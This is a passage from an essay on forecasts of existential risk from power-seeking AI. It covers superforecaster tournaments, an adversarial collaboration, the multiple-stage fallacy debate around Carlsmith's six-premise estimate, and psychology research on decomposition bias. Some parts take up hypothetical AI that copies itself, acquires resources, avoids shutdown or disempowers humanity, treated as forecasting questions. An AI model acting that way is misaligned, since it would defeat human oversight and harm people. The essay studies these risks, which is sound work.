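Different expectations about technology explain part of this. The two groups hardly differed in their forecasts of how AI would perform on three benchmarks by 2030, but the tournament's organisers thought that views on whether AGI would arrive seemed to matter. In a later survey, they asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median forecast for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, guessed that about half of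 the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful it would become. Even so, 1% is a third of the AI experts' median, which didn't assume AGI, so many superforecasters must also have doubted that advanced AI would lead to extinction.

The tournament is weaker evidence about whether argument works. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's account of the superforecaster reviews, said that barely any arguing happened, at least in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters didn't engage with the arguments in any depth. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly. The organisers asked him to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged him to look at more, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise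 among the people he dealt with. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. He referred them to Judea Pearl's work.

Some sceptics were also unhappy with the tournament. One complained of having to repeat the same general doubt about existential risk for question after question, and compared the tournament to a push poll, a survey designed to sway the people who answer it. A participant who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected instead that the background material lowered people's forecasts. It cited estimates by Toby Ord and Carlsmith, and people may have treated those as the most pessimistic respectable view and stayed below them.

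### Eight weeks of argument about one question

Some of these complaints are about time and focus, which a smaller project could fix. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with a $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 people concerned about AI were all domain experts, whom Open Philanthropy staff or others in the effective altruism community had recommended.

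For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report the median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
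| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Argument doesn't seem to have caused much of the concerned group's five-point fall towards the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. Those three would presumably have lowered their estimates even if they had never met a sceptic.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the study defined existential catastrophe much more narrowly. Its definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. If AI systems took over, killed billions of people and ran a productive economy with ten million humans left in it, that would be an existential catastrophe under Carlsmith's definition but not under the study's.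 The concerned group's 20% may therefore exclude some of the outcomes that worry it.

Scott Alexander suggested that many people in the earlier tournament hadn't had time to understand the arguments. That explanation fits the second project poorly, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. A better reason for caution is that the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which makes them less likely to converge than readers who haven't made up their minds.

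### The two groups had different cruxes

A crux is a claim that, if a person changed their mind about it, would also change their mind about the conclusion. The participants looked for cruxes in the form of questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how much the answer to each question was expected to change a person's forecast and narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

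One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to a demonstration, so a yes would make them more worried. The concerned group would be reassured by a no, because AI would have improved for years without this danger appearing. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer was expected to shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

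The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and research on it, and so bear mainly on Carlsmith's premise 3. The sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power in harmful ways, which relate mainly to premises 4 and 5. Good Judgment's panel showed the same pattern. It gave alignment difficulty a higher probability than Carlsmith did but was still far less worried overall. This limits what a decomposed report can achieve by argument alone, because a better case for premise 3 might change the minds of people who are already worried but not sceptics' minds.

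Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them. A stronger crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, but participants might also be deferring to their peers. If they are, agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems.

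The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave 40%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

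Every premise in Carlsmith's report has a deadline of 2070. A forecaster who expects the same events as Carlsmith, but centuries later, has to give disempowerment a low probability, just like someone who thinks it could never happen. Good Judgment's 5% may therefore be low in good part because some forecasters expected disempowerment after 2070. Asking for a year as well as a probability would have shown how much those later dates lowered the figure.

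A disagreement about method underlay these differences. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and drove less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust for predicting the future. A report like Carlsmith's is such an argument, so sceptics could say which premise they doubted most and still have a more basic objection to using a chain of premises at all.

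One reader of the study suggested that this difference comes from what each side has to argue, rather than from taste. Sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened, while people who expect one need several steps to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another reader replied that this may be so, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when people have no choice but to make them. On this view, if such an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that counts against it. The reply has some force, but the sceptics' failure to change their minds is weaker evidence because they distrust long arguments and would probably have been hard to persuade even with a sound one.

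*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a later journal version, changed the subtitle from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits". The new subtitle fairly describes how little the estimates converged, but the project did much better at finding out what people disagreed about.

### The forecasters' record by 2026

How much weight the low numbers deserve depends partly on how well the people who gave them have predicted AI, and the early signs are poor. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a 2023 leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. The *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* entry in the online You On AI Field Guide mentions a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark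 results that AI systems later achieved. According to the entry, the experts also badly underestimated progress, which is a reason to trust both groups less on the speed of AI.

Other forecasts from the tournament are still open. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and a 3% chance that the computation Cotra's model requires for transformative AI would be attainable by then.

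Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's importance. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a panel that has answered repeated surveys about how important AI will turn out to be. In the first survey, the superforecasters' most common answer, chosen by 38%, was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth, their most common answer was the technology of the century, chosen by 43%.

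AI systems have probably also caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares them with superforecasters' results from 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some forecasters object that the test favours AI, because the human results have not been updated, many questions depend on looking up data, and AI systems get several attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters were among the most explicit critics of the test's design. But the institute also reports that an AI system now outranks superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

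None of this directly tests the premises on which superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree most. The superforecasters' errors concern how fast AI improves, and Good Judgment's panel was more confident than Carlsmith about feasibility by 2070. Premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on how companies and governments respond to danger, which is closer to the geopolitical questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Defenders of superforecasters add that nobody has a proven record across regulation, the spread of new technology and technical progress together, so there is no one with a better record on the whole question to defer to instead.

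Still, the errors matter for the later premises. If capabilities arrive sooner than the panel expected, institutions will have less time to respond, and the sceptics' estimates rested partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly. Critics also say that many superforecasters they have spoken to barely knew the arguments about AI risk. This is less convincing as a criticism of Good Judgment's panel, whose members filled in a form that went through Carlsmith's argument one premise at a time. A reader could reasonably give little weight to superforecasters' predictions of when AI capabilities will arrive and somewhat more to their doubts about disempowerment, without treating 5% as a measurement of the risk.

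## Whether a chain of premises biases the estimate

The Good Judgment panel's median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but its median answer to the overall question was 1%. The gap may arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Several of Carlsmith's critics argue more broadly that multiplying a chain of premises tends to give too low an answer, even when one careful person supplies every number. Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016.

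### Yudkowsky's charge

His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, described in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which put his chance of the nomination at 2% or less. By late March 2016, Trump had got through four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. On Silver's figures, Trump's chance of getting through the last two was at most 25%.

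Arbital acknowledges that Silver may still have been right in August to call the nomination unlikely. Replacing his last two stages with the markets' 75% triples his estimate, from 1.6% to 4.7%, but Trump would still have been a long shot.

Yudkowsky blames three habits:

1. People don't fully condition on the earlier stages. Silver probably pictured the Trump he already knew trying to collect delegates in the spring, and not a Trump who had just surprised everyone four times.
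2. People avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.
3. People forget routes that skip a stage. Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.

He called the approach "a doomed methodology" and advised against using it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two examples, Silver's forecast and a chain of probabilities by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), he replied that he had conditioned every step on the ones before it and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He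 had also wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before building the model. He admitted that his first version had too many catch-all categories, so that "other reasons" for failure came to 75% on their own.

Kaufman defends the method more generally by pointing to businesses that predict sales by multiplying the share of people who complete each step towards a purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can count how many customers completed each step last month, and nobody has counts for Carlsmith's premises. Multiplication is harmless when the inputs are good, but Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers people write down when they have to imagine the inputs.

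### Conditioning on the earlier premises

Suppose an argument has two premises that depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether the people in charge of AI are competent. Each premise is 90% likely if they are incompetent and 10% likely if they are competent. If you think the two cases are equally likely, each premise is 50% likely on its own. As with Bates's separate draws, multiplying gives 25%, but the probability that both premises are true is 41%.

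The mistake is in the second factor. If the first premise comes true, the chance that the people in charge are incompetent rises from 50% to 90%. The second premise is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% likely, so the probability that both premises come true is 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%.

The error grows with the number of premises. Multiplying the 50% probabilities of six premises of this kind gives 1.6%, while the right answer is about 27%. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89%, and about 90% for each of the last three. Someone who conditions properly will therefore often assign high probabilities to later premises, where a cautious person is least inclined to do so.

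Nate Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that if the future passes through the first couple of stages somebody named in advance, the remaining stages deserve more confidence. Events could have gone in many unexpected directions, so whoever named those stages probably had some insight into how things would unfold.

The published reviews show how much this can matter. A reader who trusts Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner equally gets about 8% if she averages their credences for each premise and then multiplies the averages, but 22% if she multiplies each reviewer's credences and then averages the two products. The second method is right because Kokotajlo's credences make it about nine times as likely as Aschenbrenner's do that the first four premises all hold. If all four did hold, she should put nine-tenths of her trust in Kokotajlo, which makes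 disempowerment 87.5% likely. The first method instead uses the midpoint of their credences, 57.5%.

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise also tended to give high probabilities to others. Ten reviewers gave separate figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Among the five with the highest figures for alignment difficulty, the median for disempowerment was 80%, and among the other five it was 30%. All ten had instructions on the form to assume that the earlier premises were true, so a general attitude, perhaps pessimism about institutions, probably affects both answers. With only ten reviewers, this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that any one of them conditioned badly.

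Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism in his replies to Soares, who had argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to take over. Carlsmith had been thinking about changing his credence for disempowerment, because worlds in which AI does that much damage may overlap more with worlds in which it takes over than his 40% implied. Raising that credence to 60% would raise the product of the premises' probabilities to 7.7%.

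He was less sure that anything connects all six premises. The difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidates for a common cause were a very fast takeoff, general incompetence, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". The reasoning behind the last is the same as with Kokotajlo. If Yudkowsky's early predictions come true, people should take his later ones more seriously, even if they can't follow his reasons.

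### The pull towards the middle

Soares estimates that a chain of n premises could mislead someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each one into a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from the number of premises.

Carlsmith's restated argument is a partial test of this. If his credences had simply drifted towards 50%, the version with three premises should have given a much higher estimate than the one with six, but it gave a slightly lower one. The geometric mean of his credences is 36% in the short version and 61% in the long one, so he did compensate for the number of steps. But he already knew the long version's estimate when he wrote the short one, and he may have chosen numbers that agreed with it.

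Soares tried the comparison on himself. His three credences had given 77%, and he guessed that six would give less. He wrote down 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% without much thought, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either. The effect is small and comes from one person who expected to find it. But he was also on guard against it, and his views were so extreme that he had little trouble writing 95%. A reader with milder views might show a larger drop.

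### Does survival need many things to go right?

In the shorter positive version of his argument, Carlsmith asks for the chances that things go well at each stage. Soares thinks this doesn't answer his criticism, because any one of those successes is still enough to avoid catastrophe. Someone who gives each of three independent ways to survive a 50% chance will conclude that survival is 87.5% likely.

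Soares offers a chain for survival instead. Perhaps humanity survives to 2070 only if it gets at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely. Soares uses these numbers, which he says aren't his own, to show that an equally modest person can reach the opposite conclusion by splitting a different outcome into steps.

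Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that nearly everything depends on whether survival really requires all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance, or people might manage with less than 20 years. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving even when at least one condition fails. Survival then becomes

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 0.46,

or about twice as likely. Soares's chain leaves out routes to survival just as Carlsmith's leaves out routes to catastrophe.

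Pessimists can also fall into the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone might argue that 24 things will change once AI becomes more powerful than humans, and that developers must prepare correctly for every one. Even a 95% chance of handling each change gives only a 29% chance of handling all 24, if the chances are independent. But one good method might handle most of them at once, in which case 29% is far too low.

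Eli Lifland raises a similar concern in his review of Carlsmith's report, using an analogy to board games. Good players often think about win conditions, positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, a win condition would be a state in which nobody is going to deploy a misaligned system capable of taking over. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask how likely one system, or one group of systems, is to disempower humanity, and that readers may then forget how many developers have to avoid the mistake. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do it is about 65%. Real developers share methods and watch each other's failures, so their chances aren't independent, but the combined chance would still be higher than 10%.

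Carlsmith answered that a win condition is too broad a target for his report. To estimate the chance of reaching a really good future, he would also have to consider people misusing aligned AI, disappointing outcomes without any catastrophe, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could say more about the need for a state in which no developer deploys a dangerous system. The choice of framing seems not to have affected Lifland's own estimates much, since he gave 30% for the six premises together and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

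The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen asked, for each premise, whether a good outcome follows if it fails. He had no objection on feasibility. He could hardly imagine a world without incentives to build APS systems, and thought people might build them anyway out of personal desire. He also thought the future could go badly even if alignment is fairly easy. For example, aligning a system might take only a little extra computation, but companies that did this might gradually lose out to those that didn't. Or someone might use an aligned AI to set up a dictatorship, or people might give AI their present values and never be able to correct them.

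Larsen thought the premise about high-impact failure covers much of what matters, since the main hopes are that developers agree to wait until they have solved alignment, or that they solve it and then make the world harder to attack. He thought disempowerment depended too much on the speed of AI progress to judge separately, and avoiding it seemed extremely difficult to him. On the last premise, he could imagine a good outcome after disempowerment mainly if people had coordinated, perhaps after a warning shot, and deliberately handed power to a benign AI.

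Carlsmith's 5% covers only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power, so the dictatorship and the permanent bad values are objections only to quoting it as the total risk from AI. The story about competition is a better objection to the chain of premises, since careless companies could release misaligned systems even if aligned ones weren't much harder to build. Carlsmith had mentioned cases "where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway", but he told Soares that he didn't think his premises missed a lot.

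His more basic reply is that some claims do require many things to be true, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Refusing to split that prediction into parts hides why it's absurd, so he doesn't think avoiding decomposition solves the problem. The skill is in finding the number of steps an argument has and stating whatever connects them as a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, Silver should have asked about that directly.

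This seems right. In the example with competent and incompetent leaders, asking about the leaders' competence first and then working out each branch separately gives the correct 41%. The reader then has to fill in two chains instead of one, or four if a second hidden fact mattered. Carlsmith said he hoped to work on versions built around such factors, including timelines, the speed of takeoff and the competence of institutions.

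People who describe catastrophe as having many routes can make the opposite error. According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, slightly overestimating the probability of each route inflates the total when they are added up. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 3% chance, the total is 30%, but someone who gives each of them 5% gets 50%. In practice, hardly anyone does the sum. They call the case for an outcome "disjunctive" and leave the reader to feel that it must be likely. A persuasive essayist who does this is harder to correct than Carlsmith, because the essayist gives no probabilities for the routes that a reader could dispute.

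### Two sceptical chains

If multiplying stages biases people towards low numbers, the bias should be clearest in chains used to argue that something is improbable. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) built such a chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. By "transformative AGI" they meant, roughly, AI that can do nearly every human task for no more than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before.

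| Requirement | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Fast enough training on human tasks | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.06% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
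| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% |

One reader commented that the case was needlessly conjunctive because, for instance, unusually good algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The reader compared the method to asking how likely the sum of five random quantities is to be above average. Someone who assumed that each quantity had to be above its own average would answer 1 in 32, when the right answer is 1 in 2. One of the two authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which for some steps were much higher than the unconditional ones would have been.

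That reply misses the point about the five quantities. The probability that all five are above average is 1 in 32 however carefully anyone conditions, but the outcome doesn't require all five to be above average, because a high value for one can compensate for a low value of another. The reader later withdrew part of the criticism, having noticed that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did consider AI much more efficient than the brain when they estimated running costs. This reduces the problem for that step, but the other steps still don't show how success in one place would lower the requirement elsewhere.

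The same reader couldn't tell what the 60% for algorithms referred to, and was told it meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. The second requirement, training speed, depended on when the first was met, because algorithms that arrived in 2038 would leave only about four years for training.

Another commenter found a clear failure to condition, even though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had set out to condition every step and said so. Much of their 30% risk of derailment by war came from Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But by that point in the chain, the reader is supposed to be imagining a world in which chip production has expanded enormously, and Taiwan would probably matter much less there. One of the authors agreed that this was a great criticism and that they might have relied too heavily on where factories are today.

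The commenter also pointed out that the chain allows five kinds of disaster to delay AI but no surprises to speed it up. An international race, an economic boom, or an early and expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs might each put AI development back on schedule. Giving each of these a 5% chance raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, and even 1% each raises it to about 3%. One of the authors replied that they hadn't assigned probability to such cases and that it was "very reasonable to do so".

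The most serious problem with a very small product of probabilities is that the chain may have overlooked other routes to the outcome. An overlooked route worth 3% would raise Carlsmith's 5% to about 8%, which most readers would treat as much the same answer, but it would make Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% about eight times as large. The further a chain lowers the probability, the more the true figure depends on possibilities that aren't in the chain. The deadline is seventeen years off, so nobody can yet say whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were wrong, but the exchange gives good reasons not to rely on their estimate.

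The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used a shorter chain when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, quotes his five estimates. There is a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that no near-miss leads people to shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI can then defeat humanity:

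0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he wasn't committing it, because he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He thought people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Even at 90% per stage, he noted, five stages multiply to only 59%. He still took the risk seriously despite the low result, calling odds of one in fifty insane and encouraging readers to work on alignment.

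Harms replied that people can believe they are conditioning each step on the earlier ones without actually doing so. He mainly objected to taking an "outside view" of each step, which means choosing a generally cautious number because the details are hard to imagine. As an example, he gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI each year, which sounds modest but implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within a century. He also listed dangers that the five stages leave out, such as a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and humans gradually losing out to AI without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had counted misuse separately, at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment.

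The criticism seems to apply best to the two stages about alignment. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so better methods are also less likely to work. He might already have allowed for this in his 70% for better methods. If he hadn't, and the right figure were 50%, his estimate would rise to 4.3%. That is a real change, but the estimate would still be far too low for Yudkowsky and Soares to agree with him. To get above 50%, he would have to raise several of the stages to nearly 90%. He would need arguments about AI to justify that, because he can't work out which number is wrong from a general warning about multiplying.

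Harms went on to argue about the individual stages, and the exchange shows that locating the disputed step isn't always enough. He spent much of his reply criticising RLHF, a method that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, because Bentham's Bulldog had named it in the stage about ordinary training. Another reader suggested that the blogger had meant current alignment methods in general. Harms added a note admitting that, if so, much of that part of his reply might fail.

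### What the experiments found

Psychologists studied decomposition long before anyone applied it to AI. Early tests used quantities that researchers could look up. In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some people answered directly, while others estimated the components and multiplied them. Decomposition improved accuracy, especially on questions people knew little about.

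In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Armstrong got less encouraging results when they reanalysed earlier studies and ran new experiments with 280 people. Decomposition helped when the quantity was very large and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates worse on other problems. Decomposition works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole, and when their errors on the parts partly cancel. If people underestimate every part for the same reason, multiplying the parts compounds the error.

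Other experiments suggest that judging the whole in one step has its own bias. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins 48% of the time and the single draw wins 50%. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. People overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

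This result supports both Carlsmith and Soares. If catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, a direct estimate will tend to be too high, and Carlsmith's chain is a useful correction. But people will tend to be too hopeful if survival requires several things to go right and nobody has listed them. We can't tell from the experiment which description fits AI.

A detailed story can make an outcome easier to believe, even for professional forecasters. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though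 an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension alone. An essayist who describes an AI takeover scene by scene can have the same effect on readers without meaning to, and a list of conditional probabilities is a reasonable defence against it.

The list itself can mislead if it leaves things out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% to the branch for "all other problems". Another group saw a version without several major branches, including the starting and ignition systems. They should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems" to account for the missing branches, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics were not much better at noticing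 what was missing.

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation, which they called support theory. They suggested that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description seems more probable when it spells out the ways the event could happen. If s stands for how strongly the evidence seems to support a description, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

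and splitting A into particular cases usually increases its total support. In one of their studies, students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%.

A chain of premises for catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid it. Carlsmith's six premises give six ways: nobody can build the systems, nobody much wants to, alignment isn't too hard, and so on. Support theory predicts that reading such a list will make survival seem more probable. Soares's three conditions for survival give three ways to fail, so they should make catastrophe seem more probable. Both effects can occur even if neither writer chooses a biased number.

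Not all of these findings carry over to one-off events with no known answer. Bar-Hillel could calculate the correct odds, and Armstrong could look up the correct quantities. Nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe, so their experiments don't show whether 5% is more accurate than a direct estimate. The findings on fault trees and support theory carry over better, because researchers can detect those effects by comparing different groups' answers, without knowing which is right. The same is true of the 1982 forecasts, which were themselves about one-off events. These results show the direction of the bias but not its size, which could be quite different for premises that people have studied for months.

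Even a reader who knows the direction of the effect can't tell from that alone which way to correct. More than 90% of American deaths were from natural causes, so the students who considered the causes separately were closer to the truth. Listing the causes reminded them of some they would otherwise have neglected. Carlsmith's list of exits might do the same for a reader who had never considered that governments could respond in time.

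Researchers could at least measure the effect by randomly dividing forecasters into three groups. One group would estimate the risk directly, one would give credences on Carlsmith's six premises, and one would give credences on a chain like Soares's, including the chance of surviving if a condition fails. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Judgment did this, since each gave all its reviewers essentially the same questions in the same order. Large differences between the groups would mean that part of Carlsmith's 5% comes from his choice of which outcome to break into premises.

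## Where advocacy remains inside a report

Carlsmith decided which outcome to split into premises before he gave any premise a probability. He also chose the deadline, the opening argument and the wording around the final figure. Any of these choices could favour a conclusion, and they stay in place even if a reader replaces all six probabilities. The foundation that employed him could also favour a conclusion, and it chose his first reviewers and later paid for the superforecasters.

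### The question and the date

In his review of 2020, Karnofsky said the next task was to work out what sorts of risks transformative AI might pose "and what that means for today's priorities". Carlsmith addressed only the first part. He mentions that there are many ways to be excited about AI, then sets them aside, so the reader gets an estimate of one danger and nothing to weigh it against. That is a reasonable division of labour, since an engineer can report on whether a bridge is safe without estimating how useful it is. The 5% would mislead only a reader who took it as an overall assessment of AI.

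He chose 2070 to "keep vividly in mind" that many readers should live to see the outcome. That reason has more to do with attention than with evidence, since a deadline within readers' lifetimes makes the danger feel personal. He returns to the thought in his closing lines, which describe the risk that "we (or our children)" live to see humanity lose power for good.

But the same deadline also lowers the number, and Carlsmith says his main arguments don't depend on it. With the same credences, he could have reported a 7.9% risk if APS systems become feasible by 2070, or 9.9% if there are also strong incentives to build them. An advocate trying to alarm people would have had good reason to lead with one of those figures.

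### An opening without a number

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* begins with two claims that Carlsmith calls a backdrop. The first is that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and the second is that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". He doesn't assign a probability to either claim. Before estimating anything, he also advises people to approach the choice to create such agents "with extreme caution".

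The usual argument for the second claim compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, so they should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology must explain part of human dominance. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI.

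After raising objections to the comparison, Carlsmith says that "some worry about playing with fire persists", but he doesn't say how much. Whether readers think the objections ruin the comparison or barely damage it, they can't tell from the text how far their view is from his.

He then contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would be trying to spread, perhaps with more intelligence than the people containing it. This explains why misaligned power-seeking would be unusually dangerous, but gives no reason to expect it. Even so, a reader who has just pictured a clever enemy may assign higher probabilities to the later premises than one who has pictured a faulty machine.

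The opening plays no part in the calculation of the 5%. Carlsmith doesn't cite it among the reasons for his credences, and deleting it would leave the product at 5.1%. Its effect on other people's credences is unknown. To measure it, someone would have to give half of a group of new readers a copy without the opening and check whether their estimates were lower than the other half's.

A later passage reads more like an essay. To explain why people might deploy dangerous systems, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their users, but they would seize power if it got them more food and entertainment. When a pandemic begins, people can't resist using them. The story makes a fair point about temptation, and Carlsmith can stipulate for that purpose that the chimpanzees are dangerous. But readers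 also have to imagine in detail a world where alignment has already failed, and the 1982 forecasting experiment suggests that such detail can make an outcome seem more likely. In the same part of the report, though, he points out that drug companies also compete to be first and haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability.

### "Disturbingly substantive"

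Carlsmith says in his introduction that there is "a disturbingly substantive chance" that events will follow his six premises. He repeats this in almost the same words at the end and says that it, rather than the specific numbers, is his main point. He had justified the numbers by saying that they communicate better than a phrase like "significant risk". His main point is a phrase of that kind, and with the word "disturbingly" he also tells readers how to feel about it.

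Readers also can't learn much about the size of the risk from the phrase "disturbingly substantive", which stayed in the text when his estimate rose from 5% to more than 10%. But they can ignore "disturbingly" and still have the 5%. If an essay gave only the phrase, readers who ignored the adverb would have almost nothing to dispute.

A footnote about the sensitivity tests, which ran from about 1% to about 40%, has the same slant. Carlsmith says the instability is another reason not to put much weight on the numbers, then adds that one might find variation towards higher risk "especially worrying". This worry has some merit, because a person who thought the two extremes equally credible should estimate the risk at about 20%. But Carlsmith had presumably considered the high end when he settled on 5%, so worrying about it again would count it twice.

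### A value judgement among the forecasts

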